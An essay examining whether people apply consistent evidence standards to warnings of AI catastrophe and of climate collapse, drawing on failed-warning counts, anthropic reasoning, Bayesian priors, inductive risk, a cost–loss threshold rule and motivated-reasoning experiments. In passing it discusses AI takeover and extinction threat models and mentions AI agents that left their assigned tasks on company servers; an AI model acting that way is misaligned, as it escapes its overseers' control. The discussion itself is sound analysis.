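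The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced some of these mistakes to the same people. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a small group of American scientists, several with ties to industry or conservative think tanks, helped to cast doubt on the evidence about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. In each dispute, doubters said the science was too uncertain to justify strict regulation. That history is a good reason to check who compiled a list of false alarms, but not a good reason to believe in AI catastrophe. Concluding that doubters are wrong about AI because they were wrong about tobacco repeats the Rutherford argument. Doubters are sometimes right, as were those who doubted that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

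### What the counts leave out

Hansen and Tickner's figure of four false alarms understates how often warnings are wrong. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case doesn't count as a false alarm under their definition because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 warnings that regulators never acted on were groundless, and the 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, there would be 47 false alarms and 28 real risks. Even on those assumptions, which favor the doubters, more than a third of the 75 warnings would have been right.

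The 28 may be too high, though. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), objecting that they called highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

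They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with true warnings that governments ignored. Their 88 cases can't show this, because they chose only cases that someone had called a false alarm. The agency's first volume, from 2001, collected only ignored warnings, so comparing the two sets can't show which kind is more common. Mazur's sample is better because it includes both true and false warnings, though it is small and covers only health.

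The critics' lists also have problems. Many of the 88 cases come from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The review says that in some of its cases, people exaggerated a very small risk or failed to weigh it against the benefits. By that definition, a scare can be "unfounded" even if the danger exists.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. The Council's list includes the fear that nitrites in cured meat cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction, and over about twenty years the nitrite left in the meat fell to a fifth of its former level. Finding no harm from today's bacon therefore wouldn't show that the original warning was wrong. Governments similarly phased out the chemicals that were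 destroying the ozone layer. If AI companies prevent a disaster by controlling their systems better, later doubters may add AI to the list of false alarms.

Ehrlich's forecast failed for a different reason. He underestimated how much more food farmers could grow. The reason a forecast failed is usually a better guide to other forecasts than the failure itself. Ehrlich's mistake is relevant to forecasts of starvation in a warmer world, which also depend on how well farmers adapt, but not to the physics of carbon dioxide. It is also relevant to AI, since engineers may learn to control systems that look uncontrollable today.

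### Which past warnings belong in the count?

Even with perfect counts, a doubter would have to decide which one to use. The same difficulty arises in estimating the risk of death for a person who smokes and runs marathons, because smokers and marathon runners have different death rates. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects other accounts, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Someone who holds that view must still decide which facts about the runner to base her belief on.

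The same thing happens with warnings, as these three reference classes show.

| Reference class | Base rate | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0% | Only if the claim is extinction | Only if the claim is extinction |
| Warnings about a technology (Mazur's cases) | 58% | Yes, if burning fuel counts as a technology | Yes |
| Warnings about environmental harm (from Hansen and Tickner's list) | At least 32% | Yes | Not usually |

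The third figure is the share of all 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be real risks. It is only a rough stand-in, because their list also includes food and medicine and leaves out warnings that nobody ever called false. Global warming is one of the cases they judged real, so anyone using the figure to estimate how likely global warming is should first remove that case from the count.

A doubter who puts AI in the first row and climate change in the third makes the AI risk look much less likely just by describing it differently. She could just as easily say that climate activists predict the end of the world and that AI researchers are warning about a technology. To avoid this, she can choose a rule for sorting warnings before she looks at the rates. If she sorts them by how much harm they predict, warnings of human extinction from AI and from warming both go in the first row. If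 she sorts them by who gives the warning, she has to check which scientists support each claim.

The base rate is also only a starting point. A rate of 58% in Mazur's cases doesn't mean that AI catastrophe is 58% likely, since none of his cases was about anything so extreme. And a prediction can come true even if all the earlier ones failed. After 200 failures, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating chances from a record, gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance. That figure makes sense only if the new prediction is like the old ones, and predictions can differ in how well they are supported. Most people, for example, would trust an astronomer who had tracked an asteroid more than a preacher who had worked out a date from the Book of Revelation.

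Narayanan and Kapoor deny that extinction from AI has any useful reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries several. It counts past events instead of past warnings, and one of its classes is species that went extinct. A commenter suggested a closer comparison, the other kinds of human alive when *Homo sapiens* arrived, because AI systems may compete with us for resources more directly than we competed with elephants. The author basically agreed but found it very unclear how often such groups died out. Narrower classes tend to resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer past cases, and a class containing only superintelligent AI would have none.

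### Nobody could record an extinction

The zero in the first row was also guaranteed, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that we should take little comfort from such a record, since for all we know doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about natural disasters in 2005. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that disasters able to wipe it out are extremely rare, because observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped such disasters however common they were. They concluded that this survival alone can't rule out, with 99% confidence, that a typical neighbourhood in space loses all its life every thousand years.

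Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees, arguing that our survival is still evidence about the risk, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction. If there were a hundred safe planets and a hundred dangerous ones, and each dangerous planet had a 50% chance per century of losing everyone on it, then after three centuries people would remain on all the safe planets and about a dozen of the dangerous ones. The survivors would all see the same record, with no extinction in it, but about 89% of the planets that still had people would be safe, up from 50% at the start. Thomas accepts that survivors' records, taken alone, make disasters look too rare, but argues that the evidence from survival cancels this out, so the historical rate is a reliable guide.

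If Thomas is right, the Earth's long history offers some reassurance, but mainly about asteroids and other dangers that existed throughout it. That history includes no superintelligent machines and no attempt to feed eight billion people in a world 4 °C warmer, so it offers little reassurance about AI or extreme climate change, whichever side is right about survival as evidence.

### When a warning sounds like prophecy

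A related reason to doubt warnings about AI is that they resemble religious prophecies of the end of the world. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies to Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that people have often predicted that godlike beings would transform or end the world. In the discussion below it, Briggs wrote that the AI claim closely matches messianic prophecy in "modern secular clothing", which he called an exceptional coincidence at the very least. An article from the Social Science Research Council lists stages shared by religious and secular stories of apocalypse. In the last stage, believers reach a perfect world, either a heavenly kingdom or a society with advanced technology and no scarcity.

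This is an undercutting reason. If people are drawn to such stories whether or not they are true, widespread belief in one is weak evidence that it is true.

In a response to the philosopher Toby Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, a student of philosophy and religious studies used past false alarms to distinguish AI risk from climate change. Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century and about a 0.1% chance of one from climate change. The student compares AI researchers and climate scientists with evangelical Christians who expect the world to end soon. The student argues that because such predictions have a terrible record, any group that makes a new one must show how it differs from the old ones and why that difference makes it credible.

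The student thinks climate scientists meet this demand because their projections have come true and they describe a gradual process whose causes people can observe. AI researchers, in the student's view, do not meet it, partly because they have so often promised too much. A British report in 1973 recorded widespread disappointment with the field, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1981 with $850 million of government money, ended in 1992 short of its goals. The essay also draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Early Jewish and Christian writers expected God to make a new world and give people glorified bodies, and Geraci finds the same pattern in popular books whose authors expect people to upload their minds into a virtual paradise.

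A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years found this treatment uneven because the essay doesn't mention the strong apocalyptic tendencies in climate circles, although researchers such as Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky had compared parts of the environmental movement with religious sects. The commenter also said the essay was comparing "apples to oranges". Many intermediate predictions of climate science have come true, but so have many predictions about AI progress, and neither catastrophe has happened. The commenter objected to giving climate warnings an advantage, but not to trusting AI warnings less because of their apocalyptic tone.

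The student answered that the problem was that AI warnings match particular religious stories, such as a virtual heaven and a single being that remakes the world, rather than that they are gloomy. The student said that climate warnings match these stories much less, and that climate change already looks apocalyptic, with longer fire seasons and melting glaciers.

The first answer points to a real difference, but much of it concerns people's hopes for AI. Someone can think that uploading minds is a fantasy and still worry that people will lose control of machines they can't supervise. The student seems to accept this, because the essay calls AI a very real risk to humanity and ends with a warning that companies are gradually handing decisions to algorithms that maximise profit. The second answer treats serious harm from climate change as if it were collapse, which is the next level of severity.

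When another commenter pointed out that most climate scientists don't seem to predict extinction, the student explained that "apocalyptic" also covered lesser catastrophes, such as a nuclear war that killed 99% of the population. But the successful projections in the essay were of average temperature, not of catastrophes on that scale.

Some more recent AI progress has been faster than expected. A commenter gave examples, including the 2016 victory of Google's program over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the student agreed that these made AI risk somewhat more credible. Researchers who promised intelligent machines too early were wrong about how soon they could build them, but that mistake is weak evidence about whether such machines would be dangerous.

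The hardest question for the student was whether the person who first proposed the greenhouse effect was closer to a prophet or a scientist. A commenter noted that this happened in 1824, long before anyone could measure global warming. The student replied that concern about the climate had never resembled religious apocalypse, because it grew out of movements that were already dealing with other damage to nature. That explains where the concern came from, but it wouldn't have helped a reader in 1824 judge the idea. The commenter gave a better answer, which was that scientists can use theory and careful experiments to predict things nobody has seen. A reader in 1824 could have examined the theory and experiments, and a reader today can examine the arguments about AI in the same way, whatever stories they resemble.

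Other doubters apply this reason for doubt to both warnings. One commented on the essay that people see both AI and climate change in partly apocalyptic terms, that climate change is real but probably not the kind of risk people fear, and that AI could well turn out the same way. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, another commenter extended the suspicion of groups that predict doom to "global warming paranoia". Both commenters treat the two warnings alike, so they pass the consistency test. Briggs's argument was only about AI, but that doesn't make him inconsistent. To judge his consistency, we would need to know what he thinks of similar language in climate warnings.

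Applying a ground for doubt consistently doesn't make it reliable, though. Wildavsky, who had compared environmentalists with sects, was also one of the writers who called global warming a false alarm. He may have been right about how some environmentalists behave, but their behavior isn't evidence of what carbon dioxide does to the atmosphere.

Briggs mentions a reading of his argument, suggested by Jason Wagner, in which the danger from AI is real but so strange and hard to explain that people fall back on stories they already know. We would then expect the warnings to bear some resemblance to prophecy whether or not the danger is real. Suppose that 60% of real dangers of this kind would sound like prophecy, and 80% of imaginary ones. The resemblance would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and someone who had put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% should lower it to about 8%. She should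 make a similar reduction for climate collapse to the extent that those warnings also sound like prophecy.

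## When is it right to ask for more evidence for one claim than for another?

It can be right to ask for more evidence for one claim than for another if the first was less probable to begin with, or if a mistake about it would do more harm. Some people also hold that anyone who wants to restrict others must produce the evidence. Each of these reasons can justify a stricter standard for AI catastrophe than for global warming, but people often mix them up. A doubter who calls AI catastrophe "an extraordinary claim" might mean that it is improbable, that it would be terrible, or that preventing it would be expensive, and only improbability is a reason to disbelieve it.

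### Extraordinary claims

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument in his 1748 essay on miracles. If someone says he saw a dead man come back to life, Hume says, we should ask whether it is more likely that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. We should believe the testimony only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan later popularised a shorter version, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

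Psychologists faced this question in 2011, when Daryl Bem of Cornell University published nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. In the first, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or the right of a screen. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

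In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues objected first to Bem's methods. He had tried five kinds of picture in that experiment and found the effect with only one. If people had done well on the cheerful pictures instead, he could have offered a different explanation. They say many other studies in experimental psychology have the same flaws, and they wanted the whole field to change, so this was not an isolated demand for rigor.

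They also thought precognition very improbable before seeing any data, for two reasons. Nobody has explained how a future event could affect a brain. And if people could sense the future, we should see the results outside the laboratory, but casinos still make money. A roulette player who guessed the colour as well as Bem's subjects guessed the erotic pictures, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going broke.

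"Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data" illustrates the effect of a low prior by setting the probability of precognition at one in a hundred billion billion. In its example, a flawless experiment produces results that are 19 times as likely if precognition exists as if it doesn't. The probability would rise to only 19 in a hundred billion billion, so a reasonable person would still not believe in precognition.

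Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that their critics had chosen an unrealistic prior distribution, and that a more reasonable one made the experiments strong evidence for precognition. This prior describes how large an effect to expect if precognition is real, rather than how likely precognition is to be real. A result of 53.1% fits the theory well if the expected effect is tiny but poorly if it is large. So people who agree that a claim is improbable can still disagree about how strongly the same data support it.

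### A control group for science

If careful researchers can find evidence for something that doesn't exist, similar evidence for other things is worth less than it seems. Allan Crossman's essay *Parapsychology* calls the study of psychic powers the control group for science. Researchers in that field believe in what they study and follow the usual scientific rules. If psychic powers don't exist, how often these researchers get positive results shows how often those rules produce a positive result when there is nothing to find.

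Scott Alexander developed the idea in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014). Bem and colleagues had just combined 90 experiments on precognition from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, and luck could not plausibly explain the combined result. They argued that someone who began with odds of 10<sup>20</sup> to 1 against precognition should now accept odds of only 10<sup>11</sup> to 1 against.

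Alexander thought both sides had reasoned badly. By Bem's method, two more collections of the same size would make precognition almost certain, even if all the experiments shared a hidden flaw. But he also thought odds of 10<sup>20</sup> to 1 against precognition were absurdly confident. He wrote that if God announced that all 90 experiments were perfect, nobody would still call the result a coincidence.

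A small calculation shows why repeating an experiment eventually stops helping. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in a million chance that precognition is real, and a one in a hundred chance that a hidden flaw would make the experiments succeed anyway. Once there have been too many successes to be explained by luck, only these two explanations remain, and the flaw is still 10,000 times as likely. Her probability for precognition has risen to about one in 10,000, and more experiments of the same kind can't raise it further. Hume weighed miracles against unreliable witnesses in much the same way.

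Arguments about AI have a similar limit. If a reader suspects that a certain style of reasoning leads clever people to predict disaster whether or not one is coming, the hundredth essay in that style should barely change her mind. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as records of what AI agents did on a company's servers. She should apply the same standard to essays about climate change causing the collapse of civilisation. The evidence for warming itself has much less of this problem, because it comes from several independent sources.

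Alexander's favourite experiment suggests another source of such evidence. Wiseman, who doubted psychic powers, and Schlitz, who believed in them, tested whether people react physically when someone stares at them through a video link. They used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure, and each ran half of the sessions. Schlitz found an effect and Wiseman found none. Alexander couldn't explain the difference, but he concluded that a finding most deserves attention when the researchers who made it didn't believe in it beforehand. By that rule, a demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour counts for more when it comes from a doubter, and a reassuring result counts for more from someone who was worried.

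### Where a low prior comes from

Wagenmakers and colleagues accepted that believers in precognition could dispute their two reasons. Being open to dispute is a strength of those reasons, because a believer can look for a mechanism or explain why precognition fails in casinos. A doubter who calls AI catastrophe an extraordinary claim, and explains only that it seems wildly unlikely, has restated her doubt without giving others anything to check.

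A sensible prior can mislead, as an example in Hume's essay shows. An Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly in wanting very strong testimony, because he knew nothing of cold climates. But the prince's experience came entirely from a warm country, so it was weak evidence of what water does in a cold one.

AI catastrophe is more like frost than precognition. No known law of nature prevents a machine from outperforming people at everything, and since no such machine exists yet, the world would look the same today whether or not such machines would be dangerous. So neither of the reasons for doubting precognition carries over directly. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is extraordinary because it goes far beyond anything people have experienced, and so does the claim that warming will end civilisation.

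A doubter can still argue for a low prior. She might say that engineers have usually learned to control what they build, or that a species spread over the whole planet is hard to wipe out. Both are real reasons, and others can check whether she applies them to other risks. The second also makes extinction from climate change less likely. The first is about machines, but someone who trusts engineers to solve unfamiliar problems should probably also expect them to help people adapt to a warmer world.

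The size of a disaster is a poor guide to its probability. Large asteroids hit the Earth less often than small ones, but astronomers know this from counting impacts and craters, not from how bad a large impact would be.

People can also count one doubt twice. Suppose the woman at dinner gives AI catastrophe a low prior because nobody has a tested theory of it, and then gives an argument for it little weight for the same reason. If the missing theory is her only reason both times, she has counted it twice. A friend can catch this by asking what her prior would be if she ignored her objections to the argument.

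### When mistakes cost more

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that we should require stronger evidence for a claim when a mistake would be more serious. This reason for unequal standards doesn't depend on how probable the claim is. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. We should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of making such mistakes inductive risk.

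Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bomb, had wanted to be that an explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In that case, the claim that needed strong evidence was that the test was safe. When someone demands very strong evidence that AI is dangerous, Rudner's question becomes how strong the evidence of safety should be before a company runs a new system.

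Many scientists objected that their job is only to report how probable a hypothesis is, and that others can decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the figure is right, and she could be wrong about that too. His answer shows that she has to decide when to stop checking, but not that she should report a higher probability because the danger is severe.

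Heather Douglas (2000) extended the argument to decisions that scientists make much earlier in their research. Her main case was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A researcher who counts the doubtful growths as cancer will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. AI researchers face the same choice when they decide whether an agent that left its assigned task was disobeying or merely confused.

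*Inductive Risk* quotes Douglas's later advice that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error "and set burdens of proof accordingly". Douglas didn't mean that scientists may believe whatever is pleasant or useful. A regulator can ask for more evidence that a drug is safe because a mistake would poison people, but can't count the hope that it is safe as evidence.

### The threshold for acting

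We can work out how probable a danger has to be before acting on it makes sense. Call this probability *p*, the cost of acting *C*, and the loss that acting would prevent *L*. If we act, we pay *C* whether or not the danger is real. If we don't, our expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

act when *p* > *C*/*L*

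Ruth, a councillor who distrusts computer models, thinks there is only a 17% chance that the new pesticide would wipe out the valley's bees. Suppose a ban would cost farmers $400,000 and losing the bees would cost the valley $4 million. The ban is then worth its cost if the chance of losing the bees is above 10% ($400,000 divided by $4 million). Ruth should vote for the ban even though she thinks the warning is probably false, because doing nothing has an expected cost of $680,000.

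If farmers have already used so much of the pesticide that a ban would save only half of that value, *L* falls to $2 million and the threshold rises to 20%. Ruth should then change her vote and oppose the ban, even though she still thinks there is a 17% chance that the bees will die out.

It is consistent to demand more evidence before stopping AI development than before taxing carbon if stopping AI would do more harm relative to the harm it prevents. The same person may need little evidence to support a measure with few drawbacks, such as letting outside inspectors test AI systems. When a doubter says the evidence about AI isn't strong enough, it helps to ask which measure they think it fails to justify.

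The rule applies only when we can measure *C* and *L* in the same units and care only about the average result. It also leaves out the option of deciding later. If a larger field trial could settle the question by autumn, and the bees would survive until then, the council should probably wait.

The rule is hardest to apply to extinction. If *L* is enormous, *C*/*L* is tiny, and under the rule we should act on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions would seem to justify stopping AI development, so they think it is vital to ask where such a figure comes from.

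### Who has to produce the evidence?

A burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and what happens if neither does. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden. A juror who thinks the defendant is 60% likely to be guilty should acquit him, but she doesn't have to believe he is innocent.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that a government owes people a better explanation when a policy demands large sacrifices, and much larger ones from some people than from others. For example, stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify would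 force people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk of extinction, but not why they might underestimate it. They defend this choice with a general rule that people who want restrictions must defend the estimates they cite, which in this case are the high ones. They say possible underestimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people used low estimates to justify restrictions.

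This rule also applies to climate policy. A ban on petrol cars limits what people can do, so its supporters must justify it to the public. They can do so by citing measured warming and its effects. If they argue instead that civilisation will collapse without the ban, they are in much the same position as people who want to restrict AI to prevent extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that work across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. One reader objected that the risk could also be high, and asked whether the policies should do good in that case too. That is a fair request, because a policy tested only against negligible risk may be far too weak if the risk is high.

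The principle about freedom protects people from companies as well as governments. A company that releases a system that might be dangerous is acting on its own controversial belief that the system is safe, and strangers may suffer if the company is wrong. We make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but we expect anyone who wants to ban a book to show that it does harm. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether it is more like the medicine or the book, though neither rule is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

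### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen also argued that we should go ahead with AI, on the grounds that nobody can foresee its effects. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine.

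Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and considered three. The first is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either. This depends on the choice of reference class. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone, but in about a dozen cases, by Alexander's reckoning, a more intelligent human species has wiped out the one before it. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance, but anyone could make that figure smaller by inventing more outcomes. The third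 is that we should put the chance at zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this with early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, and the virus turned out to spread that way.

Alexander adds that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same weakness as the argument from a hundred outcomes, because it treats the two outcomes, true and false, as equally likely. He may be right about his example, a sentence made of nonsense words. But people who understand a claim about AI always know something relevant, and Alexander himself puts the chance of extinction at 33%.

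Cowen, who didn't say that AI would certainly be fine, has a better defence than the three that Alexander considered. He claims that imagining the distant future pushes people towards pessimism, because it is easy to describe how a society could be destroyed and hard to describe how it will hold together. If so, people would find arguments for disaster persuasive whether or not disaster was coming, so being persuaded by one is weak evidence that it is. He could add that, since we can't predict the results of a new technology, we do better to follow a general policy, and that going ahead with new technologies has worked well since the discovery of fire.

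That is an argument from experience, so it doesn't need to assume that the unknown is safe. Its weakness is that the record comes from technologies that could not have killed everyone. With one that could, a policy of going ahead might succeed a hundred times and still end in extinction the one time it failed. Cowen's own example of fossil fuels also complicates the policy, because even if people were right to start burning coal without knowing where it would lead, they still had to take account of later evidence that it was heating the planet. Someone who goes ahead with AI likewise has to decide which discoveries would make him stop.

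### The climate version

Opponents of cutting emissions have long argued that we should wait because future emissions, warming and adaptation are all uncertain. If they conclude from this that waiting is safe, they make the mistake Alexander describes.

An essay in Asterisk argues that the uncertainties about climate change are themselves sufficient reason to reduce emissions. It notes that the economist William Nordhaus called his book *The Climate Casino* because the risk is enough reason to hedge. In his DICE model, damage rises with the square of the warming. Warming of exactly 3 °C would cost about 2.1% of world income, while an even chance of 2 °C or 4 °C would cost about 2.4% on average, because the extra damage at 4 °C is greater than the savings at 2 °C. Greater uncertainty about warming therefore raises the expected damage even if the average warming stays the same.

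This calculation doesn't carry over directly to human extinction from AI, which either happens or doesn't. If someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, she should act just as she would if she knew it was 10%. Uncertainty by itself gives her no reason to raise or lower that figure, but it does mean she can't be confident that the danger is negligible.

The Asterisk essay also objects that many climate activists now treat talk of uncertainty as denial. If uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions, activists don't need to hide it. People who worry about AI more often appeal to uncertainty openly, but they then have to admit that the effects of restrictions are uncertain too.

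### Precaution on both sides

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, we should prevent a possible catastrophe even if it is unlikely and we can't prove that it will happen. This seems to favour restricting AI, but delaying AI might also lead to a catastrophe if AI could help to stop a future pandemic. A rule that forbids any choice with even a small chance of disaster would forbid both building AI and stopping it, so it couldn't help us choose. Climate policy has the same problem, since a country that closes its nuclear power stations for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal.

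The threshold rule can also handle cases where acting is risky, if we count those risks as part of its cost. Suppose the farmers in Ruth's valley would replace the banned pesticide with one that has a 5% chance of poisoning the river, and the poisoning would cost $10 million. That raises the expected cost of the ban by $500,000, to $900,000. If the ban would save all the bees, the threshold rises from 10% to 22.5%, and Ruth should vote against it.

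If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, a cautious person should oppose restrictions. But their claim is also about a possible catastrophe, so it needs as much evidence as the claim that AI is dangerous.

### Terrorism and climate change

People often apply a precautionary standard to one danger but not to another. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) asked why Americans supported costly measures against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but were fairly indifferent to climate change.

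The Bush administration also demanded more evidence for climate change than for terrorism. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were a certainty. Earlier in 2001, President Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, citing its cost and the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to require action, incomplete knowledge did not justify doing nothing about warming, because almost nobody could have put the chance of serious harm from it below 1%.

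Cheney's rule is a bad one anyway, because it treats a 1% chance of danger as a certainty. Under the threshold rule, we should spend at most 1% of the loss we would prevent, but Cheney's rule could justify spending up to a hundred times as much. Bush could have defended the difference by arguing that the treaty would cost a great deal and prevent little warming. People could then have checked this claim about *C* and *L* against the costs and benefits of the war on terrorism.

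Sunstein thinks most people weigh costs and benefits intuitively. A recent and vivid attack makes a danger feel more likely, and outrage at the attackers makes people more willing to pay. People give little thought to harm that is decades away. He expected Americans to support major action on climate change only if they thought the cost was acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, convinced them they would benefit fairly soon.

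It is consistent to want more evidence for a policy that costs more and does less good. But having recently seen one danger on television isn't a reason to demand stronger evidence of another danger. The incidents of 2026 could affect opinion about AI in the same way, and people who have just read about them should be careful not to treat the publicity as additional evidence.

The Week's *The shared flaw of our fights against terrorism and climate change* makes a similar complaint about Donald Trump and Al Gore. It says both believe that even a small chance of catastrophe calls for sweeping measures, and that they disagree only about which catastrophe. Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) warns against both panic and complete neglect. Someone who demands strong evidence for only one of two dangers can easily neglect that one while panicking about the other.

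### A rule for unequal standards

Someone can consistently demand more evidence for one claim than for another if they can state their reason in general terms and accept it wherever it applies. "AI catastrophe needs more proof because it is science fiction" is about only one claim. A general version would be "claims about things nobody has ever observed need more proof", and anyone who accepts that should also want more proof that warming will end civilisation.

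It is reasonable to want strong evidence before supporting any policy that would cost trillions. Someone who holds this standard has to apply it to the more expensive plans for cutting emissions too, though they may find that the evidence for warming is strong enough to justify them. The cost of restricting AI is not a reason to think that AI is safe.

People who fear an AI catastrophe often say that we shouldn't wait for strong evidence when everyone might die. This position is consistent if they also apply it to engineered diseases, nuclear war and extreme warming, and to any credible argument that the restrictions they want on AI would put everyone in danger. If they demand a tested model only for that last argument, they are as inconsistent as the doubters they criticise.

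## Do people judge evidence unevenly, and does checking for it help?

People judge evidence unevenly. In dozens of experiments, they have rated the same study or policy more highly when it favoured their own side. Psychologists still argue about how much of this is bias, because it can be reasonable to distrust a surprising result. People have given more even ratings when asked to check how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way.

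The main experiments examine the habit behind isolated demands for rigor, although none of them is about AI and most of this research is about American politics.

### Two invented studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers switched which method supported deterrence for some of the students.

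Students who judged only the methods should therefore have rated the two results about equally on average. They didn't, and neither did the 118 people in Guess and Coppock (2020), who saw nearly the same materials online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from −8 to 8, of how well the researchers had carried out each study.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
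|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study finding that it doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In the 1979 experiment, the students' reactions changed as they read. After seeing only a study's result, both supporters and opponents said their views had moved toward it. After they also read about the methods, critics' complaints and the researchers' replies, the groups diverged, and each said that both studies, including the one that contradicted its view, had left it more convinced of what it already thought. The details seem to have given people what they needed to explain away a result they disliked.

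The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart is much less secure than the claim that people rate it unevenly. The students in the 1979 study reported how far their views had moved, but nobody measured those views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in which people read essays on controversial issues. The ratings were substantially uneven, and there was polarization in what people reported about their own views on the death penalty. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views directly has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

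Guess and Coppock also point out that everyone in the original experiment read one study for each side, so there was no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. People can apparently rate a study as poor and still be slightly persuaded by it.

### Arguing with the other side

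Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people treat arguments they dislike. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They repeatedly told the students to be even-handed and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

In one task, the students saw a board of 16 hidden arguments labelled by source, such as the National Rifle Association, and could open eight. The students who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. In another task, students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it. Those with strong views or good political knowledge generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent 25–50% longer reading opposing ones. In the second experiment, students also wrote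 down their thoughts, and those about opposing arguments were almost entirely attacks.

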